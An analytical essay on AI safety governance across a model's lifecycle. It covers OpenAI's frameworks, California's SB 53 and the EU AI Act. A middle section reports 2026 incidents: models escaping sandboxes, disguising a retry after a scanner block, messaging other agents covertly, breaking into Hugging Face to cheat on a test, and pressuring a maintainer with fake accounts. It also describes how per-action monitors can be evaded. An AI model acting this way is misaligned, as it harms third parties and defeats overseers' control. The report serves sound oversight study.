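Even the cybersecurity rule turned out to be unclear. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as its first with High cybersecurity capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had crossed the threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this classification should have triggered the misalignment safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI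 rejected this reading but admitted that its wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI says the safeguards are necessary only when High cybersecurity capability comes with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

The text gives some support to both sides. The list of required safeguards sets no condition about autonomy, but the risk description beside it mentions autonomy. The Midas Project has the stronger argument, since a reader would normally look for requirements in that list. Stein-Perlman had noticed the ambiguity the day version 2 came out, ten months before the dispute, and OpenAI had not corrected it. In July 2026, Fortune reported that experts were again asking whether the company had put these safeguards in place.

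### Safeguards without a level of assurance

Stein-Perlman mainly criticized OpenAI for naming types of safeguard without stating how sure it had to be that they worked. Version 2 requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which OpenAI can establish through one or more of several claims. Stein-Perlman objected that this phrase could describe the right standard for any level of danger and so committed the company to very little.

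The problem is most serious for misalignment. OpenAI lists tests of a model's behaviour, and even the record of earlier models, as possible evidence that a model is aligned. But a misaligned model might cause harm only very rarely, so it could pass every test and still cause harm during deployment. Stein-Perlman also wanted a safety buffer. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools may bring out more, but it adds no margin for this.

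OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the new version has stronger requirements for minimising a risk sufficiently. The claim has some merit, because staff must choose a way to measure how well each safeguard works and a minimum result. Under IEC 61508, however, engineers set a numerical target before they design the safety system. OpenAI's framework contains no such target, and staff could choose one after seeing how the safeguard performs.

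Stein-Perlman still preferred version 2 to its predecessor, which had a single sentence on alignment and nothing comparable on internal deployment.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is the public summary of the safety and security framework that the EU Code requires. It is also the framework that OpenAI must publish under California's SB 53. The full framework written for the EU Code may contain firmer dates than the summary.

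The Frontier Governance Framework covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the second and third of its three risk tiers closely follow the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels. OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023 and dropped it in 2025. The new framework includes the related risk of manipulation but defines no tiers for it, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after deployment may address it better than testing beforehand.

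In several ways, this framework is wider than the Preparedness Framework. It applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, far below OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. It also names more stages after release:

- **Monitoring and incidents.** OpenAI watches for misuse and safety incidents, investigates them and reports them where the law requires.
- **Changes to the model or its use.** For models under the EU rules, OpenAI updates the Model Report if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. Further post-training could do this, as could new uses or a serious incident.
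- **Six-monthly decisions.** OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The text has no provision for a planned release that slips.

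The Frontier Governance Framework gives less attention to the earlier stages. Risk assessment "may" take place during development, but the only set time for the tests is before deployment. OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable, but the framework does not set a time for this assessment, so training and internal use could both come first. It has no rule about halting development at the top tier. It also depends on legal definitions of a frontier model, whereas the Preparedness Framework can apply to a dangerous model of any size.

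Internal use is in scope only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. That would exclude an employee using an internal model to plan a cyberattack, although OpenAI's security measures include staff screening and monitoring of unusual activity.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

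A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. In the report, the developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. "Deploy" in this law means making a model available to a third party, so use by the developer's own staff does not trigger the report.

Two other duties make internal use a separate stage. First, the developer must explain in its published framework how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The developer must also explain there how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Second, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk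 from internal use. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing. The public cannot obtain them through the state's public records law.

None of this prohibits internal use of a dangerous model. The law requires a review process and regular summaries, but the developer decides what result is acceptable. The law also treats circumvention of oversight as one example of the risk from internal use, while OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework treats it as the only one, so the framework appears narrower on this point than the law it is meant to comply with.

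SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and prohibits them from making materially misleading statements about their compliance, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Midas Project could therefore present the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute as a possible breach of state law. That argument may be harder to make now because OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its California framework, and that document has no specific rule on misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use. A lawyer could still point out that OpenAI describes this framework and the Preparedness Framework as jointly setting out its practices.

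### A model that reaches High during training

Suppose OpenAI is training a coding model that is large enough to fall under both the EU rules and SB 53, and that turns out to have High cybersecurity capability. The dates in this example are invented.

| Date and event | Due under the Preparedness Framework | Due under the Frontier Governance Framework or SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March: forecasts suggest the model will reach High | Work on safeguards; a test during training, if OpenAI expects a severe risk before release | No dated duty |
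| 1 April: a test during training shows High capability | Review by the advisory group; High security controls | Security for the unreleased weights, as for any covered model |
| 20 April: thousands of staff start using the model as an agent | Capabilities Report, if the agent substantially advances the frontier; misalignment safeguards, though OpenAI might dispute this | Review under OpenAI's framework, if the use is extensive; a summary of any internal-use risk assessment to California on the regular schedule |
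| 1 June: public release | Capabilities Report, Safeguards Report, misuse safeguards and leadership's decision | Tests, a finding that the risk is acceptable, and a Model Report; California's transparency report |
| 1 September: customers can fine-tune the model | New assessment, if the existing reports no longer fit | Updated Model Report, if the change undermines the case for accepting the risk |
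| 10 October: OpenAI discovers a critical safety incident | Review of the safeguards, if there is evidence that they are not working | Report to California within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; possible update of the Model Report |
| 1 December: six months after release | No dated duty | Decision on whether to update the Model Report |

The events of March and April could have happened in a less orderly sequence than the table shows. If OpenAI had not forecast a severe risk, it could have skipped the test during training and discovered the High capability only when it assessed the model for internal or public use. It might then have put the security controls in place weeks after the model became dangerous enough to need them. OpenAI has since argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to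 produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would add a gate during training, where version 2 has one only for Critical models.

The requirements also depend on the capability category and level. If the model had High biological capability instead, it would still need security controls in April and misuse safeguards in June, but staff could start using it on 20 April without the specific safeguards against misalignment. If the model reached Critical on 1 April, OpenAI would have to stop development that day, at least until it specified a standard for continuing.

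Neither framework contains a retirement stage. The six-monthly decision covers only OpenAI's "most capable frontier models", so it could lapse for a model that newer ones have overtaken, even if customers still use it. The weights would probably stay protected for longer, because the security controls have no end date and the Frontier Governance Framework lists storage among the sources of systemic risk.

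## Incidents in 2026 during training, testing and internal use

Most duties in the developers' frameworks apply at or near release. In three incidents that became public in 2026, models took unauthorised actions during tests or internal use. Two involved OpenAI models that OpenAI itself was testing or using. The third involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing.

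### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company had already announced that this model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

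In one internal evaluation, the model improved on the record for a public benchmark. It had been told to post its results only to OpenAI's Slack. After about an hour, it found a weakness in its isolated environment and posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record entries cite it. The leak did little harm, but OpenAI could not undo it, just as a developer cannot recall open weights.

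In another task, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security scanner blocked the first attempt, the model disguised the next one. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a monitor that checked one action at a time might not detect what the sequence was leading to.

The model was at the internal deployment stage, and OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed these failures. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may have required a Capabilities Report before this use began. The framework probably did not require misalignment safeguards, because those apply only to large-scale internal use and OpenAI called this use limited. OpenAI paused access anyway and did not attribute the pause to a rule in either of its frameworks.

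During the pause, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. The company also added a monitor that follows a whole task and can interrupt it. Staff then replayed a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low-severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on one machine, but it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

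OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so a company should start with limited, monitored use and learn from it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, welcomed the pause but warned that patching one failure after another is like sitting on a time bomb. The replay tested the safeguards on failures OpenAI already knew about, so it doesn't resolve that objection. OpenAI had applied the new safeguards to internal use, but its research teams were running other models without them.

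### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July, the day after that post, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, a test they were taking of how well they can exploit software flaws. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many copies of it were running as agents, each on its own task and supposedly cut off from the others and from the internet.

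OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, traces the incident back to May, when the model was still in training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports an alert in June.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents in a shared software service, during training | No response recorded |
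| Late May | Reached the internet | One team noticed the messages and some of the internet access, but the leaders of the later response did not know how significant they were |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the shared service | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
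| 8–13 July | Restored their messages and internet access, then broke into Hugging Face | Had not yet noticed |
| 13–19 July | Broke into part of OpenAI's own research network | Began stopping the tests on 19 July, after a new alert |

OpenAI began stopping the tests 54 days after the agents first reached the internet and 22 days after the June alert. When the shared service failed in July, OpenAI repaired it and carried on from the same point. Under IEC 61508's rule for modifications, the engineers would have asked which earlier phase the failure affected, which might have led them back to the training runs.

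The harm occurred during validation, but some of its causes lay in post-training. OpenAI later found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Training had rewarded these attempts. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common.

The design of the test made matters worse. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, even on hopeless tasks. Most had already found the answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grader also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

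OpenAI had left its deployment safeguards off because filters against hacking would have hidden how well the models could hack. Its Preparedness Framework calls for this kind of test, using a model that almost never refuses. The company later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. The tested configuration was therefore more dangerous than the one the public would have received.

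It is hard to find a duty that clearly covered this situation. If the model had High cybersecurity capability, it needed security controls during development. However, the Preparedness Framework doesn't make clear whether a test with many agents counts as the kind of internal deployment that also needs misalignment safeguards. The checks before public release could not have applied to a model OpenAI didn't intend to release.

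*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Under version 2 of the framework, tests during development depend on forecasts of a model's capabilities, so underestimating a model can also lead OpenAI to skip the test that would have corrected the mistake.

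Outsiders have examined only part of the incident. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis in August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the training runs, the June alert and most of the intrusion into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI is therefore the main public source on why nobody stopped the test sooner.

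### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Also in July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The test ran with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute says no harm resulted.

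The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance can't fully explain its behaviour. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising a test.

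The model was again undergoing validation, but this time a government institute was running the test instead of the developer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mainly requires the company to report on its models' risks, and it can't bind the institute. ISO/IEC 5338 allows for different organisations to be responsible for different stages, whereas the developers' frameworks mostly assume that one company does everything up to release.

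OpenAI has since taken a small step towards filling this gap by promising, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), to recommend security controls to outside groups that run high-risk tests on its model Astra. These groups can ignore the recommendations, so they are weaker than a gate.

### Testing as a hazard

Each of these cases involved misconduct during a test, including the first, where the model published its results during an internal evaluation. The frameworks treat tests mainly as a source of evidence about a model that informs its release, and they rarely address how a test could harm other people.

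Under IEC 61508, another measure has to protect a pressure vessel while its automatic shut-off is out of service. OpenAI switched off its safeguards for ExploitGym and relied on isolation, which failed. A comparable rule for AI would require substitute protection before anyone disables a safeguard. It would also specify who must stop the test and on what evidence, and give agents an acceptable way to abandon an impossible task.

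This lesson may be too narrow. The agents in the Hugging Face incident first exchanged messages and reached the internet during training, so a rule that covered only tests would have applied too late. The same hazard exists whenever a developer runs capable agents with tools, whether for training, testing or internal work.

Safer tests can also be less informative. If OpenAI had left its filters on, it might have underestimated the model's hacking ability. For a model headed for release, that mistake could expose far more people to harm than a contained test would. One compromise is to give the model imitation targets. OpenAI built a simulated version of the hardest ExploitGym tasks with decoy systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. A simulation doesn't harm anyone, but a model that recognises one may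 behave better than it would against a real target. The replays with newer Claude models suggest that this is a practical concern.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress on 23 July, also treats testing as a special case. It names the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger, but according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require developers to report certain events only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The incident began inside a structured test and ended on another company's servers, so a developer could argue that it was exempt. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, which may explain why the bill might exempt the incident it names.

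Three incidents can't show how often tests go wrong, because that would require a count of similar tests that ended without trouble. They are also a selection from a larger number of reports. The magazine that published *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) also ran stories about Claude breaching three companies after escaping a test and about a similar disclosure by Meta. All three incidents covered here involved hacking or long autonomous tasks, so they reveal little about tests for biological risks.

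The incidents also don't prove that a written gate would have prevented the harm. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff received an alert and let the test continue. A rule might have made them stop, but only if it had left them less room for judgement.

### The August pause and the designation of Astra

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident. In its research clusters, it also stopped running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. On 18 August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

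OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. An outside review that began that summer had found unmonitored reinforcement learning runs. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so a company competing closely with others has a reason to monitor less.

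On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model that had no part in the Hugging Face incident. It paused internal work on Astra wherever that work did not meet new security requirements, while other work continued. On 28 August, it restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released the model two days later.

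Despite the Preparedness Framework's rule on halting development at the Critical level, OpenAI never announced a complete halt. It delayed parts of the work and continued the rest under stricter controls. This can be read as consistent with the framework, because by the time OpenAI made the designation, it also considered the safeguards sufficient for release. For 25 days before that, it could not rule out the Critical level, but on a literal reading the duty to halt had not yet begun. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy treated being unable to rule out a threshold as equivalent to crossing it.

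The announcement of 1 September also partly defined the Critical standard, which version 2 had left open. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards had to address both misuse by attackers and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It applied the requirement on unauthorised actions to internal development as well as public use. This is broader than version 2's rule for High models, which depends on large-scale internal deployment. But OpenAI set out this broader requirement in a blog post about one model, two days before the release.

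### A second pause and a proposed gate on training

The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that on 20 September, with the new controls in place, an agent in training exploited a configuration fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the work after two and a half hours. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added further barriers.

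This response was far better than the one in the summer. If the alert was of the highest priority, though, it still took longer than the 30 minutes allowed by the August rule. Most of the delay came after a person had started investigating. OpenAI has since introduced a central system called Control Room, which cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. That speeds up the final step, but a person still has to give the instruction, which nobody did in June.

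On 28 September, during this second pause, OpenAI published its proposal for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI aspires to make the documents full safety cases, but says the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because each new level of capability brings complexity.

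The Preparedness Framework would not have stopped the runs in May and June unless OpenAI had judged the research model Critical. With the proposed documentation, someone might have had to ask about the messages between agents before training continued. That would depend on who reads the documents and whether that person can refuse to let training continue, because the team that noticed the messages in May evidently did not get the attention of the people who later led the response.

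### OpenAI's three stages

Less than two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, explicitly set out a lifecycle of three stages, each with its own safeguards. The table is based on the summary by 日本時事新聞. Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend.

| OpenAI's stage | Use of the model | Main safeguards | Nearest comparison stages |
|---|---|---|---|
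| Research | Training, tests and staff use inside isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring | Pretraining, post-training, validation and part of internal deployment |
| Internal deployment | Everyday work by staff outside those environments | Alignment, filters and monitoring | Internal deployment |
| External deployment | Use by customers and the public | Alignment, filters and later investigation of suspicious users | Release; operation and monitoring |

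In this account, a model must pass a safety review before staff use it outside isolation and another before its public release. Each review covers the safeguards as well as the model. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

The stages depend on what a model can access. A model in internal deployment can access the internet and the company's Slack, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as a major change in risk. Stages based on access suit the incidents better than stages based on release, because the model that attacked Hugging Face was never going to be released but would have been subject to the research controls from the start.

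It also reverses the usual pattern, in which controls get stricter as release approaches. OpenAI says research needs strict controls because the models have not finished their safety training and take many actions that no person checks individually. It adds that researchers sometimes run them on a scale that ordinary users don't, as when OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. The company says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at this stage.

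The account still leaves out the planning, data and retirement stages. It is also doubtful that the account legally binds OpenAI. The company's designated framework under California's SB 53 is the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers internal use only in some cases, so OpenAI could probably change its practice on internal reviews without breaching it.

In August, OpenAI promised a revision of its Preparedness Framework meant to bring safeguards for training and deployment together. It had not published the revision by early December, so the framework still set no conditions for starting an ordinary reinforcement learning run and had no clear rule for tests with the safeguards off.

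By then, OpenAI was proposing rules for the whole industry. Under the proposal, described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before taking a model past each agreed capability limit. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. The proposal leaves open where the first limit should be and what a developer would have to show to pass.

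## Where EU law starts and ends a model's life

The safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice ties many duties to the "entire model lifecycle", but its glossary doesn't define the phrase. The wording comes from two recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the AI Act. Under Recital 114, providers of models with systemic risk should continuously assess and reduce those risks, taking appropriate measures along the model's whole lifecycle. Recital 115 extends this to cybersecurity, qualified by "if appropriate". Neither recital specifies when the lifecycle starts or ends.

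The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) come closest to defining a model's lifecycle. They specify when it starts but not when it ends, so readers have to infer the end from when particular duties stop.

### The large pretraining run

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of the "large pre-training run", the foundational run on a large body of data that gives the model its general abilities. All later development by the same provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after the model is placed on the market. The Commission chose this broad approach because some techniques, such as distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, make it hard to tell where one model stops and the next begins. The Commission added the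 detail about later development in the final text, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the guidelines with the earlier consultation paper.

The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

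Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission applies this to "such models throughout their entire lifecycle". If a company released a model in June 2025 and then spent a year on reinforcement learning that made it far more capable, the 2026 version would still seem to have until August 2027, because all later versions count as the same model. After that deadline, treating them as one model favours safety, because the company has to keep assessing the model through every update and can't treat a new version as a fresh start.

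Choosing a purpose, analysing hazards, collecting data and doing any small trial runs all come before the start date. Excluding trial runs matters little if they are small, but the guidelines set no size threshold for a "large" run.

The data stage is a more serious omission. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few safeguards that can survive an open release, and a company normally makes that choice before pretraining, and so before the lifecycle begins. EU law does cover the data indirectly, because providers must document how they trained the model, publish a summary of the content they used, and assess the sources of systemic risk. But a company could do all of this after making its main decisions about data.

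The start date also appears to conflict with Article 2(8), under which the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is placed on the market. Read alone, the article would exclude pretraining altogether. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A from when the Code was still in draft, treats Article 2(8) as a general rule with exceptions. Several duties concern the development of models intended for the market, and Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from development.

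This is the better reading, because a duty to give notice during training would otherwise make no sense. But it makes the early duties depend on a company's intentions, so a company that had not decided whether to sell a model could argue that those duties had not yet begun.

### Notification before training ends

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute reaches 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Companies reserve their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the large pretraining run starts. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the notice can be due before that run, and therefore the model's lifecycle, begins.

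The total must include the computing power providers use for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating private training data, including samples they later discard. Providers need not count safety tests or failed experiments.

Suppose a company plans to use 7.0 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining, 0.8 × 10²⁴ for generating private data and 1.0 × 10²⁴ for post-training:

7.0 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 8.8 (× 10²⁴)

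This is below the threshold, so no notice is due. Halfway through pretraining, the company decides to expand post-training to 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations:

7.0 + 0.8 + 3.2 = 11.0 (× 10²⁴), or 1.1 × 10²⁵

The company now has two weeks to notify the Commission, although it has not started any post-training.

The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so the true figure behind the first estimate could have been as high as 11.4 × 10²⁴, already over the threshold. For this reason, a company whose estimate is too low to require a notice must still monitor its actual and expected compute use.

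Providers also do not have to count the compute used to train a larger model when they distil a smaller one from it. The smaller model could therefore inherit many of the larger model's abilities while staying below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but only if it knows enough about the model.

The company must notify the Commission but doesn't need its permission to continue training. It can argue in its notice that the model does not pose systemic risk, but the duties specific to systemic risk apply while the Commission considers the argument. Planned safeguards don't support this argument, since a model that needs them still poses the risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, those duties end, even if the model stays on sale for years.

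### When a modified model gets a new provider

Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indicator of such a change.

Suppose the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A third of that is 2 × 10²⁵.

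| Who modifies the model | Compute used | Result under the indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Another company that knows the original figure | 5 × 10²⁴ | No new provider |
| Another company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure | 5 × 10²⁴ | New provider |
| Another company that knows the original figure | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | New provider |
| The original developer | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Same model, same provider |

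The first two companies do the same work but get opposite results. When a modifier can't know or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission instead uses a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make its customers responsible for a model they have only lightly modified.

A new provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties. The original developer can do the same amount of extra training, or far more, without creating a new model. It isn't always clear who modified a model, for instance when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's servers. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

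Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. Lawyers at DLA Piper describe institutions that quickly changed the capabilities of open-weight models by fine-tuning them with far less than a third of the original compute (*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission could still find such a change significant, because the one-third figure is only indicative, but a company below it will probably conclude that it has no new duties.

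The European Commission expects few current modifications to meet the test and calls it mainly forward-looking. It chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. It also reasons that an original provider can't reasonably foresee the changes in risk from such large modifications. This implies that the provider should foresee many smaller modifications, including attempts to remove safeguards, and allow for them in its own risk assessment.

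### Models that never leave the company

If a company intends to put a model on the EU market, the Commission's approach covers the weeks or months in which staff use it before release. It is less clear whether the Act applies to a model the company does not plan to release. Andrš (2026) raises this question in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, in connection with the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI had never planned to release the model mainly responsible. Andrš warns companies not to assume that such models are out of scope.

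The argument that the AI Act doesn't cover models used only internally starts with Article 2(1)(a). The Act applies to providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which includes supplying a system for their own use. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. The Act's definition of these models also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Recital 97 adds that the obligations for models don't apply when a model is used for purely internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

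Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out this argument in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* and finds it unpersuasive. Pistillo relies mainly on another sentence in recital 97, under which a provider's model counts as placed on the market when the provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Companies usually have to do this to make a model useful to staff, because the model needs an interface, tools and access to code.

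Pistillo also considers whether "placing on the market" could include use in the provider's own business. The legal definition covers supply, even free of charge, for "use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity". But Pistillo concedes that this reading would remove most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service. A better argument appeals to the law's purpose. If internal general-purpose models were exempt, the Act could apply to a company's weaker internal AI systems but not to its most dangerous ones.

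The Commission's guidelines count some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as use in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial product would probably qualify, while one that only runs experiments might not. The Commission's earlier questions and answers went further by excluding models with systemic risk from the exemption for internal processes. The guidelines' list of examples doesn't repeat that exclusion. If it still holds, recital 97 covers any frontier model that a company builds into a system and puts into service for its own staff in the EU.

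A company could still rely on the exemption in Article 2(6) for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo suggests interpreting it by analogy with REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which treats small-scale scientific experiments more leniently than product development. The exemption would then cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not one that helps train the company's next commercial product. Pistillo admits that the boundary is unclear, because scientific projects can be enormous, like the Large Hadron Collider, and a general discovery about AI may later improve a product.

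American developers may have a better defence based on where they use a model. "Putting into service" means supply for use in the Union, and Pistillo leaves open how courts will interpret those words. If an American company runs a model on US servers only for staff in the US, it may not have put anything into service in the EU. That would be harder to argue if engineers in a Dublin office used the model every day. The Act also covers AI systems outside the EU if people in the EU use their output, such as research results sent to European colleagues, but this provision doesn't mention models.

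The case for coverage is therefore strongest for a model with systemic risk that staff in the EU use for ordinary work, and much weaker for one still in testing. Even on Pistillo's reading, Article 2(8) excludes at least some research and testing before any deployment, internal or external. The model that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so OpenAI could argue that it had not yet put the model into service.

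*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper) adopts Pistillo's interpretation, so it isn't independent support for it. The paper adds that the Code requires a Model Report only when a company places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators would mainly see the company's general framework and any reports of serious incidents. This is hard to reconcile with recital 97, because an internal model that counts as placed on the market should need a Model Report too. In practice, a company that doesn't think its internal model counts as placed on the market won't submit one, and the AI Office may not know that the model exists.

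The Code doesn't settle the dispute. Its glossary defines use of a model as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors", which clearly includes the developer's staff. Signatories also promise to continue with development, release or use only if the systemic risks are acceptable. But the Code's main checkpoint, with its full assessment and Model Report, comes when a model is placed on the market. The Code also can't extend the Act to models that the Act doesn't cover.

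The regulator is unlikely to provide a quick answer. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and plans to use formal powers when those prove insufficient. Such discussions may change a company's behavior, but they don't produce a ruling that others can rely on.

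### When the duties stop

The European Commission describes the lifecycle as lasting through a model's "development, market availability, and use". So a model that a company no longer sells but still uses would remain within it. The Code ends different duties at different points. Post-market monitoring lasts until the provider withdraws the model. Security duties last until the provider publishes the weights for anyone to download or securely deletes them. Providers must keep their records for ten years after placing the model on the market, even if they delete the model sooner.

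Suppose a company places a model on the EU market on 1 March 2027 and withdraws it from sale on 1 September 2029. It keeps the weights, as developers may do with retired models, and securely deletes them on 1 June 2040.

| Duty | When it ends |
|---|---|
| Post-market monitoring | 1 September 2029, on withdrawal |
| Keeping records | 1 March 2037, ten years after placing on the market |
| Securing the weights | 1 June 2040, on deletion |

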